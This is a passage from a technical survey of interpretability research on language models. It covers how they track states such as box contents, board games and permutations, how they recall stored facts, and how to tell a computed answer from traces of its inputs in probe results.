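If the model has no list, it must get from "Box 1" to "peach" in some other way. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes one way models do this in stories where nothing changes later. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes hers contains.

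Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B marks each character, container and drink in a story as the first or second of its kind. In a story where Carla's container holds coffee, the second drink, the model copies the marks for Carla and her container to the token "coffee", where they serve as an address. When the question names Carla and her container, the model copies the same marks to the final token, where they serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink's mark, "second drink". The model then looks back again and uses this mark to fetch the word "coffee".

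Activation patching supports this account. The researchers ran the model on another story, with the characters and containers in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the right answer was "tea". They then copied the final token's activations from that run into the original run. Copying them at a layer between 34 and 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activations must therefore have carried a position, "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original text. After layer 56, copying them produced "tea" in all 80 test cases, so by then the final token held the word itself.

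Much of this work does not depend on the question. The model links Carla, her container and the coffee at the story's tokens, which causal masking prevents from attending to later tokens. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training favours this arrangement because the question isn't available while the model processes the story. Answering every possible question in advance would be wasteful, so it is better to store information with an address and fetch it when needed.

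When the answer depends on combining two parts of the story, the model seems to do more of the computation once it reaches the question. If the text adds that Carla can observe Bob, she should also have a belief about his container. The patching results suggest that the model retrieves the relevant information about Bob at the question and answer tokens, between layers 24 and 31. Before the question, the activations hold the information about who sees whom and about Bob's drink, but perhaps not Carla's belief about the drink. Exactly what the model retrieves at this step is uncertain, because the stories had only two characters.

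Tang and colleagues found a similar route for the boxes. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and can each draw on different tokens. By patching individual heads, the researchers identified four groups that pass information along. For the peach in the running example, the steps are:

1. In early layers, heads at the "1" in "the peach is in Box 1" attend to that phrase and record the peach's position in the order of objects (group D).
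2. In middle layers, heads at the "1" in the query attend to the earlier "1" and collect this position (group C).
3. Also in middle layers, heads at the final "the" attend to the query's "1" and bring the position to the last token (group B).
4. In later layers, other heads at "the" use the position to find the object, and raise the score of "peach" (group A).

Only the first step can happen before the query. The model retrieves the watch from "Put the watch into Box 1" in a similar way. Mostly different heads bind the watch to the box and collect its position, but much the same directions of the residual stream carry that position.

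Patching again showed that the final token's middle-layer activations carry objects' positions in the text rather than their names. In one pair of texts, the first had the apple and the photo in Box 1. The second had different objects in a different order, and its Box 1 held the orange, which came second in the opening description, and the pear, which came first among the Put operations. When the researchers patched the activations from the second text into the first, the model tended to name the jade and the map, which had those same positions in the first text but were not in Box 1.

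When asked what a box contained, CodeLlama-13B often gave only part of the answer. On texts with a single Put operation, its first choice of object was correct 91% of the time, but its full list was exactly right only about 19% of the time. It usually listed either the objects already in the box or the ones the operation added, but rarely both.

### A tag that removes objects from every box

Removing an object is harder to trace because the result is a word that the model does not output. Tang and colleagues compared an object's score in texts with and without a sentence removing it. In CodeLlama-13B, adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects mentioned in the text, but it raised the removed object's score much less. The removed object's score therefore fell relative to the others, even when the sentence removed it from a box that the query did not mention. The effect was stronger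 for the queried box, which suggests that there is also a weaker mechanism that takes the box into account.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each pairing of object and box as absent, present or removed. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could decode the removal at both "jar" and "2", most clearly around layers 5 to 10. They did better at the box number, but erasing the removal tag there did not restore the object to the model's answer, whereas erasing it at the object's name in an early layer did. The model therefore uses a tag attached to the jar alone rather than to its pairing with Box 2. These tags also stay within their own sentences. Probes trained to read the combined result of all operations so far scored close to chance, which is further evidence against a running record.

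When the prompt says the apple is moved to Box 1, the model puts a removal tag on "apple" and a tag for the apple's presence on the new box's number. It is unclear how the model weighs these two tags when asked about Box 1. Tang and colleagues did not find the full mechanism for removal.

This crude rule causes no errors in the researchers' original texts, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object and removed objects never come back. The researchers wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations where the rule should fail. They also tried to fix the failures by erasing the removal tag at the object's name, using the single layer where this worked best.

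| Situation | Omissions, CodeLlama-13B | Omissions, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3, and the query is about Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, the text removes the one in Box 0, and the query is about Box 3 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0, and the query is about Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

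An omission is a case where the model wrongly left out the object, and the repair rates count only omissions. The repair worked less well in CodeLlama on texts where the peach returns, which also require the model to account for the order of the two operations. Llama hardly ever failed on those texts, so its 50% repair rate is based on only a few cases. Its low failure rate also suggests that the larger model has some way of accounting for order.

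The predicted failures are good evidence that the model largely ignores the box when it processes a removal, but they do not show when it works out the contents. A model that kept a running record and updated it with the same faulty rule would also lose track of the hat. The probes are still the main evidence that the model assembles the contents when queried.

### Board games and shuffled objects

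Models trained on board games seem to show the opposite. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. An Othello player places a disc on a square and flips any opposing discs enclosed between it and another of the player's own. The model learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, with no description of the board or rules. Its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a model trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions in only 0.02% of cases.

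Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict the state of every square from the model's activations after a given sequence of moves. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes trained on an untrained network. They also altered the activations to change a disc in the probe's output, and the model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board.

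However, their linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, which led them to conclude that the model had no simple linear representation of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned that conclusion by changing the labels. On the same model, linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached about 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%. The model represents each disc relative to the player whose turn it is, so its representation of a black disc changes with every move. Adding the probe's directions to the activations changed the model's moves about as reliably as the earlier method.

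The same thing could have happened with the boxes. The global probes were linear, read one token at a time and used box numbers as labels. Their failure shows that a record in that form was mostly absent or hard to read, but the model could still have had a record in a different code, or one that only a non-linear probe could read.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) obtained similar results with real chess games. Linear probes on his 16-layer model classified 99.6% of squares correctly, against 74.7% for an untrained model. To check that the model used this information, he subtracted the direction for a piece it was about to move from the model's activations, without changing the list of moves. The model then chose moves that were legal without that piece 92% of the time, compared with 40.5% without this change. *Revisiting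 the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applied new probing methods to Othello in several other language models.

The board is available after every move, but the Othello model must be working out much of it afresh from the list of moves each time, rather than updating a stored board. An update needs the previous board as its input, so each update has to happen in a later layer than the one before. Nanda and colleagues point out that a game of 60 moves would therefore require about 60 layers, and the model has eight. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a successful linear probe on an Othello model with only one layer. Late in the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than a fully correct board, so the model may also have shortcuts that do not need the whole board.

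Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how a transformer can do this without going through the moves one at a time. They trained small language models on sequences of up to 100 permutations, each of which rearranges three or five objects, and had them output the resulting order after every one. Let a₁, a₂, … be the permutations. Composing them from left to right needs one layer for each step. But composition is associative, which means that

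a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄).

The model can therefore combine neighbouring pairs in one layer, pairs of pairs in the next, and so on. After layer ℓ, the vector at position t covers the last 2^ℓ permutations, so the model needs about seven layers for 100 permutations.

The two procedures would give different probe results. If the model worked step by step, the share of positions where a probe could read the final order would grow by a constant amount per layer. With pairwise combination, it should roughly double with each layer. Li, Guo and Andreas found the doubling pattern, and their activation patching results were also consistent with pairwise combination. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then found the rest of the answer by pairwise combination. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, but they caution that matching these patterns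 does not prove that a model uses exactly this algorithm.

With this method, a middle layer may represent the combined effect of the last eight permutations without representing the order of the objects at any moment. A probe for the current order would find nothing there, even though much of the computation is complete.

### Why the boxes may be different

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models do not track the boxes incrementally because the texts contain everything needed for the answer. "Peach", "apple" and "watch" all appear in sentences that mention Box 1, so the model can find them with a few parallel look-ups. An Othello move specifies only the square where the new disc lands. Which discs it flips depends on the position, and those flips affect what later moves will flip. If a model waited until a query to work all this out, it would have to follow long chains in which each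 step depends on the last, and it could run out of layers. Combining moves at earlier tokens avoids this problem.

Chess fits this explanation less well. Chess notation names the piece and the square it moves to, so the latest move to a square usually shows what stands there, unless the piece has since moved on or been captured. A model could recover much of the board with look-ups like those for the boxes, so the notation does not explain why a chess model works out all 64 squares at every move.

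A better explanation may be what the model has to predict. In a game transcript, the legal next moves depend on the board, so the end of every move works as a query about nearly the whole position. For the permutation models this is literally how training worked. If sₜ is the order of the objects after t permutations, Li, Guo and Andreas minimised

−Σₜ log p(sₜ | a₁, …, aₜ),

which penalises the model after every permutation for which it gives a low probability to the correct order. Karvonen also found that his chess model estimates the players' skill, which helps it to predict their moves. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", by contrast, knowing the contents of Box 1 does little to help predict the next word.

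If this is right, the game and permutation models show only that a transformer can compute a complete state in one pass when its next prediction depends on it. They don't show that a transformer keeps a record without a query, because a query follows every move. They were also trained much more on their task, with up to 20 million examples, whereas the models that read about boxes were general-purpose models and often got the answer wrong. Some of the permutation models began as ordinary pre-trained language models, so such models can learn to compute the state this way. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether ordinary language models do so for situations described in natural language.

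The box texts do contain smaller queries. After "Remove the jar from Box", the best prediction is the number of the box that holds the jar. If models compute only what the next word requires, the jar's location should be decodable at the word "Box", but the contents of all seven boxes should not. Tang and colleagues report probes at the object names and box numbers in the operations, but not at the word "Box".

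The two explanations also make different predictions for texts that include "Move everything in Box 0 to Box 1" and ask about a box only at the end. If models keep no record because the text names the objects, they should start to keep one when an instruction moves objects without naming them. If models compute a state only when the next word depends on it, they should still compute it only at the query, and make more mistakes as the chain of moves grows longer.

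## How facts learned in training are recalled when a question asks for them

The box texts contained all the information the models needed to answer. A model that answers "Africa" to the question "Which continent is Kenya located in?" has to get that fact from its weights, because the question doesn't include it.

One place where the weights can hold such a fact is an MLP. Leaving out some details, an MLP takes the activation x at one token and adds

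W₂ σ(W₁x)

to the residual stream. Each row of W₁ works as a pattern, and multiplying it by x gives a large number when x matches. The function σ lets strong matches through and suppresses weak ones. Each match then adds the corresponding column of W₂, scaled by the strength of the match. Suppose one row of W₁ matches the vector for "Kenya" and the corresponding column of W₂ points towards "Africa". The MLP then adds something like "Africa" to the stream whenever the model reads the name. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these weights to a switchboard whose wiring represents factual connections. On this picture, a stored fact is a tendency to add one vector when another arrives, and no activation represents it until then.

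### Gathering attributes at the name

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J recall facts in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 queries that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). Because the name comes first, causal masking prevents the computation at "Music" from depending on "is owned by".

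The researchers applied the logit lens at the last token of each name and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. They then measured what share of these appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, ignoring common words. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list at layer 40 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Little of this information comes from the initial token vectors, whose average for a name gave a share of only 4.1% in GPT-2. Cancelling the MLP updates in a run of early layers cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

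A model's activations can therefore contain a good deal of relevant material before the model has processed the full question, though some of that material is wrong. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

To find out when this material reaches the last token, where the model predicts the answer, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from that token over several consecutive layers. Blocking its access to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its access to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect came in earlier layers. The order was the same for sentences that put the request before the name, as the Kenya question does. Applied to that question, their account has three steps:

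1. In the early and middle layers, mostly through the MLPs, the model adds attributes of Kenya to the activation at "Kenya".
2. Attention carries information about the request, that it is for a continent, to the last token.
3. In later layers, attention from the last token to "Kenya" extracts "Africa".

In GPT-2, the answer was the top-ranked word in at least one attention update to the last token for 68.2% of the queries. This fell to 30.2% when the researchers blocked attention to the name. When attention extracted the answer, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average at the name, out of some 50,000 tokens. Attention therefore did more than copy the most prominent word, and its selection seems to depend on the request. It is less clear how GPT-2 answered the other queries, although the MLPs sometimes supplied the answer.

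### Reading an attribute with a linear map

The extraction step is sometimes surprisingly simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied 47 relations, such as the instrument a person plays or the capital of a country. Let s be the activation at the name in some intermediate layer, and o the final activation from which the model predicts the answer. With the relation fixed, the rest of the network is a function F that turns s into o. Near an example s₀,

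F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀).

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Averaging over eight examples gives a single map for the relation,

o ≈ βWs + b,

where W is the average Jacobian, b is a constant vector and β corrects the size of the first term. The researchers then applied the map to new names and checked whether it gave the same answer as the full model.

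In GPT-J, the map's answer matched the model's more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations. The map did much worse when applied to the name's initial vector, so it relies on the attributes that earlier layers add. Hernandez and colleagues also ran the map backwards to calculate how to change the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Such edits tended to succeed for the relations where the map was accurate, which is evidence that the model uses the information the map extracts.

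The map can also recover a fact that the model does not output. The researchers gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, then had it complete the sentence again. The model's top answer was true only 2% of the time. The map for the relation, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. This is latent knowledge in the ordinary sense, though people already know the answer in this case.

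However, the map comes from prompts about capitals, so the person reading the activation supplies the request. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) separated the two contributions in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and built one map for capitals and another for largest cities. The full capitals map got 12 of the 22 capitals right, and still got 12 when they kept its constant b but took the term βWs from the largest-cities map. The constant alone got none right. Most of the request therefore seems to be in b, while βWs carries information about the country that suits either question. When they replaced βWs with a term computed from the neutral prompt "[name] is known for", the score fell to 7, so the neutral prompt does not bring out everything the map uses.

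### Changing the request partway through

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tested whether altering the request inside a model would make it produce a different fact. Their main experiment put the Kenya question to Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers. They read and changed activations only at the last token of the input, just before the answer.

To measure which continent an activation favours, they first averaged the activations at each layer separately for each continent, using questions about two African, two Asian and two European countries. The three averages define a plane, and an activation counts as favouring Africa over Asia if its position in the plane is closer to the African average than to the Asian one.

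They then paired questions about countries on different continents, such as Kenya and China, and subtracted one activation from the other. From the difference they removed the part that lies in the continent plane, along with a direction that marks which of two listed records a prompt asks about. What remained, scaled to length 1, is the request direction r. If h and h′ are the activations for Kenya and China, the Kenya activation's coordinate along r, measured from the midpoint of the two, is

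α = r · (h − (h + h′)/2).

Deleting the request component replaces h with h − αr, which puts the activation halfway between the two requests. Reversing it replaces h with h − 2αr, which moves the activation to China's side. The researchers computed r from one wording of the question and tested it on two others, using 24 new pairs of countries and 96 questions in all. As a control, they made eight random changes of the same length and subtracted the largest of their average effects from the effect of the real change.

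The table shows the results of changing layer 32, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first measure is how much the log-probability of the right continent fell relative to that of the other country's continent. The second is a difference of squared distances in the continent plane, so the two scales are not comparable.

| Change at layer 32 | Loss of preference for the right answer | Loss of right-continent content at layer 36 | Answers that switched |
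|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2.42 (1.72 to 2.98) | 1,103 (−62 to 2,134) | 0 of 96 |
| Reversal | 7.20 (5.42 to 8.63) | 6,271 (3,408 to 8,771) | 15 of 96 |

Reversing the request direction changed some answers and the content the model formed four layers later. But most answers stayed the same even after the reversal, whereas replacing the whole activation with the other country's switched all 96. Deleting the direction had no clear effect on the later content, so the experiment shows that this direction can steer recall but not that recall depends on it.

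The request and the answer seem to develop together. The request direction distinguished the two countries at every layer, but changing it affected answers only from layer 28 onwards. The direction began to grow relative to the whole activation at around layer 21, where the content measure favoured the right continent on 69.8% of questions. That figure reached 96.9% at layer 28 and 100% at layer 33. Wei and colleagues calculated this sequence afterwards from the same data, so it needs confirmation on new questions.

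There are two reasons to be cautious about calling r a request. First, every question in the experiment asks for a continent, so r distinguishes between countries, such as Kenya and China, rather than between requests for a continent and requests for a capital. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the second step in the account of Geva and colleagues. Second, the two countries in each pair are always on different continents, so r could contain continent information that a plane fitted to six countries misses. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that removing the plane does not remove every possible encoding of the continent. Pairs from the same continent would be a useful check, because changing Kenya to Nigeria should change the capital but not the continent.

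The researchers also tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, but only on prompts that list two countries and ask about the first or the second. They used one request direction for all pairs. In all three models, deleting this direction did less damage in later layers than in earlier ones, while deleting continent content still did a lot of damage. Later layers therefore seem to depend less on the request and more on the content, but this result depends on how the request is measured. In Qwen, a direction computed separately for each pair kept its effect in late layers. Deleting that direction also made a change about five times as large as deleting the shared one, so it is unclear whether its orientation or the size of the change explains the late effect.

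The content seems partly tied to the words that express it. A change calculated from prompts with answers such as "Africa" and "Asia" also shifted answers from "African" towards "Asian" in all three models. But when the prompt assigned an arbitrary code word to each continent, the same change worked for only one of the 11 code assignments that the models could use reliably.

### Which attributes are available before the request

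The experiments on names suggest that some attributes are already prominent when the model has read the name, while others become readable only once the model is asked for them. In OLMo-3-7B, a linear map reproduced the model's answers 87.5% of the time for the capitals of countries but only 7.5% for people's fathers.

Rohweder and colleagues tested whether such differences depend on what the model associates with a name before any relation is requested. They computed an average Jacobian from the prompt "[name] is known for", applied it to each name's activation, and measured how highly the result ranked the answers to 28 relations. Although this calculation uses no information about the relation, the ranking correlated at 0.74 with the accuracy of the linear maps across relations. In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. The ordinary logit lens predicted accuracy better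 in three of those six, but the margin was wide only in Qwen3 8B Base (0.79 against 0.66).

When the model wrote freely about each subject, it mentioned the right country for 96% of cities, but a person's father only 11% of the time and a superhero's archenemy 6% of the time. Attributes it mentioned unprompted also tended to rank highly in the readout from the name.

Prediction is much weaker for individual facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.24. One reason is that a name can bring up the wrong subject. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top-ranked token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for work on whistleblowing.

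A failed linear readout does not prove that an attribute is missing. In GPT-J, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% for the chief executives of companies, although the model correctly named 69 of them when asked. The activation for the company's name could hold the executive in a form that these methods miss, or the model could compute the answer only after the request. The test is also harder for such relations. Almost every company has a different executive, so a map built from eight companies has to produce names that were not in its examples, whereas eight examples can cover most of the possible answers for continents.

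### Estimating knowledge from the name alone

Even when a specific answer can't be read from the activation at a name, that activation may indicate whether the model will be able to answer. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave models the text "This document describes [name]" and trained a linear probe, KEEN, on the activations at the end of the name. KEEN takes an average of the activations from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the network and estimates the share of questions about the subject that the model will answer correctly.

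The researchers used 3,472 subjects with about five questions each and tested the probe on subjects left out of its training. Across six models, its predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. Views of a subject's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, so the probe detects more than how well known a subject is. In a second test, probes trained to predict the accuracy of model-written biographies reached correlations of 0.66 to 0.77.

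When Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, the probe's scores for those subjects rose, while its scores for other subjects tended to fall.

This is good evidence that something at the name tracks how much the model knows, but the score doesn't show what it knows. A model could have a general signal of familiarity that contains no information about which continent Kenya is in. The comparison with page views doesn't rule out such a signal, because page views are only a rough measure of how often a subject occurs in the training data. For elicitation, the probe would be most useful for deciding which answers to distrust, but it can't replace asking the question.

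### Whether the weights contain facts or a procedure

A model can calculate 17 × 43 by a general method, but it can't work out a country's continent from its name that way. Something in the weights must therefore link Kenya to Africa. Researchers disagree about whether a distinct part of the weights records this link or the answer comes only from many parts working together.

The switchboard description supports the first view, and so does one result from Geva and colleagues. They inspected the weights of individual attention heads without running a prompt through them. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights had the answer among the ten strongest links from part of the name. This comes close to looking up a fact in the weights. But the researchers already knew which answer to look for, and finding an unknown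 fact this way would be much harder.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, patched activations and found that computing an attribute takes several necessary steps, often several layers apart, and that a model can have more than one route to the same fact. They reject the idea that facts sit in specific MLP layers. They are not sure whether models use the extra routes in ordinary runs. Where recall mainly happens may also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-type models, whereas Qwen-type models rely more on attention. Combining results from GPT-J and Qwen into a single account is therefore risky.

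A distributed fact could still be stored, just as a file can be split across a disk. A better test is to replace the facts and keep the procedure. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, using a one-layer transformer trained on artificial facts. When training could adjust the initial subject vectors, each came to hold all of its subject's attributes added together, and a simple linear map could read each attribute. The researchers then replaced every fact with a new random one, wrote the new facts into the subject vectors and left the MLP unchanged. Without further training, the model answered many of the new questions correctly. The MLP had learned to select the requested attribute from the facts held in the subject vectors.

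When the researchers kept the subject vectors fixed during training, they could no longer read the attributes from those vectors, so whatever the model memorised had to be in its other weights. Either description can therefore be right about a transformer, depending on how it learned.

In a large language model, a comparable test would change the link between Kenya and Africa without changing the other weights. Success on one prompt would prove little. Geva and colleagues cite work by Hase and others, who changed facts by editing weights outside the locations that tracing methods had identified. If the Kenya edit changed a stored fact, it should also affect answers to other wordings, requests for a list of African countries, and longer questions that depend on Kenya's continent, but not what the model says about Nigeria. If it changed only one procedure for producing the answer, the model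 should still produce "Africa" when a question triggers a different procedure.

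## Telling a computed answer from traces of its ingredients

Much of the evidence about when a language model forms an answer comes from probes, which are used to read the answer from the activations at a given token. A probe can succeed before the model has worked out the answer, because the activations may contain only the ingredients, which the probe itself combines. It can also fail after the model has worked out the answer, if the activations contain it in a form that the probe cannot read.

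### Usable information

In information theory, the entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain Y is, in bits. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is the amount by which learning X reduces that uncertainty. Claude Shannon's measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that an encrypted message therefore has high mutual information with an opponent's plans, even if nobody can break the code.

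Xu and colleagues define a measure for limited observers. They first choose a predictive family V, which is the set of predictors that the observer may use, such as all logistic probes. Each predictor f turns an observation x into a probability distribution f[x] over the values of Y. It can also make a prediction f[∅] with no observation. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that the family can reach or approach:

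H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

Putting ∅ in place of x gives H_V(Y | ∅), the uncertainty without the observation. The usable information is the difference between the two:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

A small example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair bits, and let y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The two bits settle y completely, so they provide 1 bit of Shannon information about it. A logistic probe on the bits computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c and predicts y = 1 with probability σ(z). Whatever the weights are,

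z(0,0) + z(1,1) = z(1,0) + z(0,1).

A good probe would need both values on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which is impossible. Some weights classify three of the four cases correctly, but the added loss on the fourth exceeds the reduction on the other three. Because the loss is convex in z, the probe minimizes its average loss by setting z = 0 everywhere and always predicting ½. That loss is 1 bit, the same as without x₁ and x₂, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0.

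Now suppose a network computes one more number from the bits, h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1. Then y = x₁ + x₂ − 2h. A logistic probe that also receives h can use z = s(x₁ + x₂ − 2h − ½), and its loss approaches zero as s grows. The usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit. The Shannon information is still 1 bit because, by the data processing inequality, no processing of X can increase it.

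This lets us describe answering on demand exactly. Let X₀ be all the activations up to the last full stop before a query about Box 1, X₁ the activations at the query, and Y the contents of the box. With the query fixed, X₁ is a function of X₀, so it cannot contain more Shannon information about Y than X₀ does. But if the model assembles the list of contents only at the query, then for a family V of simple probes, I_V(X₀ → Y) is low and I_V(X₁ → Y) is high.

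The description depends on V. If V includes larger networks, the contents may already be usable at the full stop, because a larger network can combine the separate records itself. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly non-linear code can leave little usable information about a variable, so low usable information does not show that the answer is missing.

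### How powerful a probe may be

A stronger probe misses less of the information in a model's activations, but it can also compute more of the answer itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure this second risk. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. They compared these with probes trained on a control task, in which each word is given a random label that a probe can only memorise. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

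A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels but also 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its success on the real labels is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the score on the random labels to 80.6% and barely lowered the score on the real ones.

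Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy of always using the best probe available. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations contain about a property, every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. On this view, there is no real difference between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning to extract it.

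As Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, the argument implies that a model's activations contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does. This is because a model almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from them. *Pareto Probing* (2020) accepts this and concludes that maximising accuracy alone only tells researchers about the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues therefore argue for defining ease of extraction more formally.

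Their measure is unsuitable for determining when a model computes an answer, because it counts the contents of Box 1 as present as soon as the text settles them, regardless of what the model has computed. A claim that an answer is readable at some token must therefore specify what is reading it, as usable information requires.

Control tasks have their own weaknesses. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.48% on random labels. That would make it the least selective method compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain information about the random labels. The control also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the likely shortcut was an activation's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control assigned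 the same random label to all activations from the same position.

Training a probe on random labels tests how much it can memorise, but does not test whether a probe for a sum reads the sum from the activations or reads the two numbers there and adds them itself.

### Digits that are present but hard to read

Shalev Merin, an independent researcher, developed tests for this problem in the preprint *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026). Merin set the thresholds for most of the tests before running them and reports several failures. The first experiments used two ordinary transformers, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two looped ones, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, which run the same layers up to four times.

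Shalev Merin began with a value that needs no computation, the last digit of a number in an arithmetic question, and looked for it at the last token of the prompt, where researchers often probe for intermediate results. An ordinary probe, trained on some questions and tested on others, predicted the digit with an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.27, where chance is 0.10. With about 45,000 training questions, the best accuracy was 0.52, in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

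The activations still contained the digit. Shalev Merin wrote ten versions of each question that differed only in that digit. Because of causal masking and the otherwise identical wording, only the digit can make their later activations differ. For each question, Shalev Merin subtracted the average activation of the ten versions and trained the same kind of probe on what remained. On new questions, the probe's accuracy averaged 0.79 to 0.88 in three of the models and ranged from 0.92 to 0.97 across the states tested in Ouro-1.4B.

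The ordinary probe fails because the digit changes the activations only slightly, while a different question changes them much more along the same directions. Subtracting the average removes the part that depends on the question. This requires several versions of the question, so the method shows that a digit is present but cannot read it from a single new prompt. The gap also depends on the prompts, since an ordinary probe reads both last digits almost perfectly when the prompts differ only in their numbers, as in "What is 247 plus 580?"

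Other words leave similar traces. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with "43 red benches" and varied the colour. At the last prompt token, where the answer begins, the minimal-pair probe for Ouro-1.4B identified the colour with 0.99 to 1.00 accuracy. If an irrelevant colour is detectable there, the numbers that a sum depends on probably are too, and a successful probe for the sum may be using them.

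### Three tests for a computed value

The first test sets a copy ceiling. Suppose the activation contains only separate traces of two digits, f(a) + g(b). A linear probe's score for any candidate answer is then one number that depends on a plus another that depends on b. The same probe could get any such score from one-hot codes, which represent each digit as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that digit's place. Shalev Merin therefore trains a probe on one-hot codes of the inputs and uses its accuracy as the ceiling. This applies the idea of *Conditional probing* (2021), which measures the usable information that a representation adds to a baseline B:

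I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X).

Accuracy above the ceiling shows that the model has combined the inputs somehow, but not necessarily that it has computed the answer. When Ouro-1.4B read questions of the form "What is A plus B?", the sum was readable well above its ceiling at the last token of the prompt. But the unrequested difference, a − b, was readable even further above its own ceiling. A general mixture of the two digits can make many of their combinations readable at once.

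The operation swap tests for this. Each problem has a twin that differs only in the operation, for instance "gave her 13 more stickers" and "took 13 of her stickers". After removing the copies, Shalev Merin measures how much of the remaining variation in the activations depends on a + b and how much on a − b. Let D₊ be the sum's share minus the difference's share on the addition problems, and D₋ the reverse on the subtraction problems. Then

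I = (D₊ + D₋)/2.

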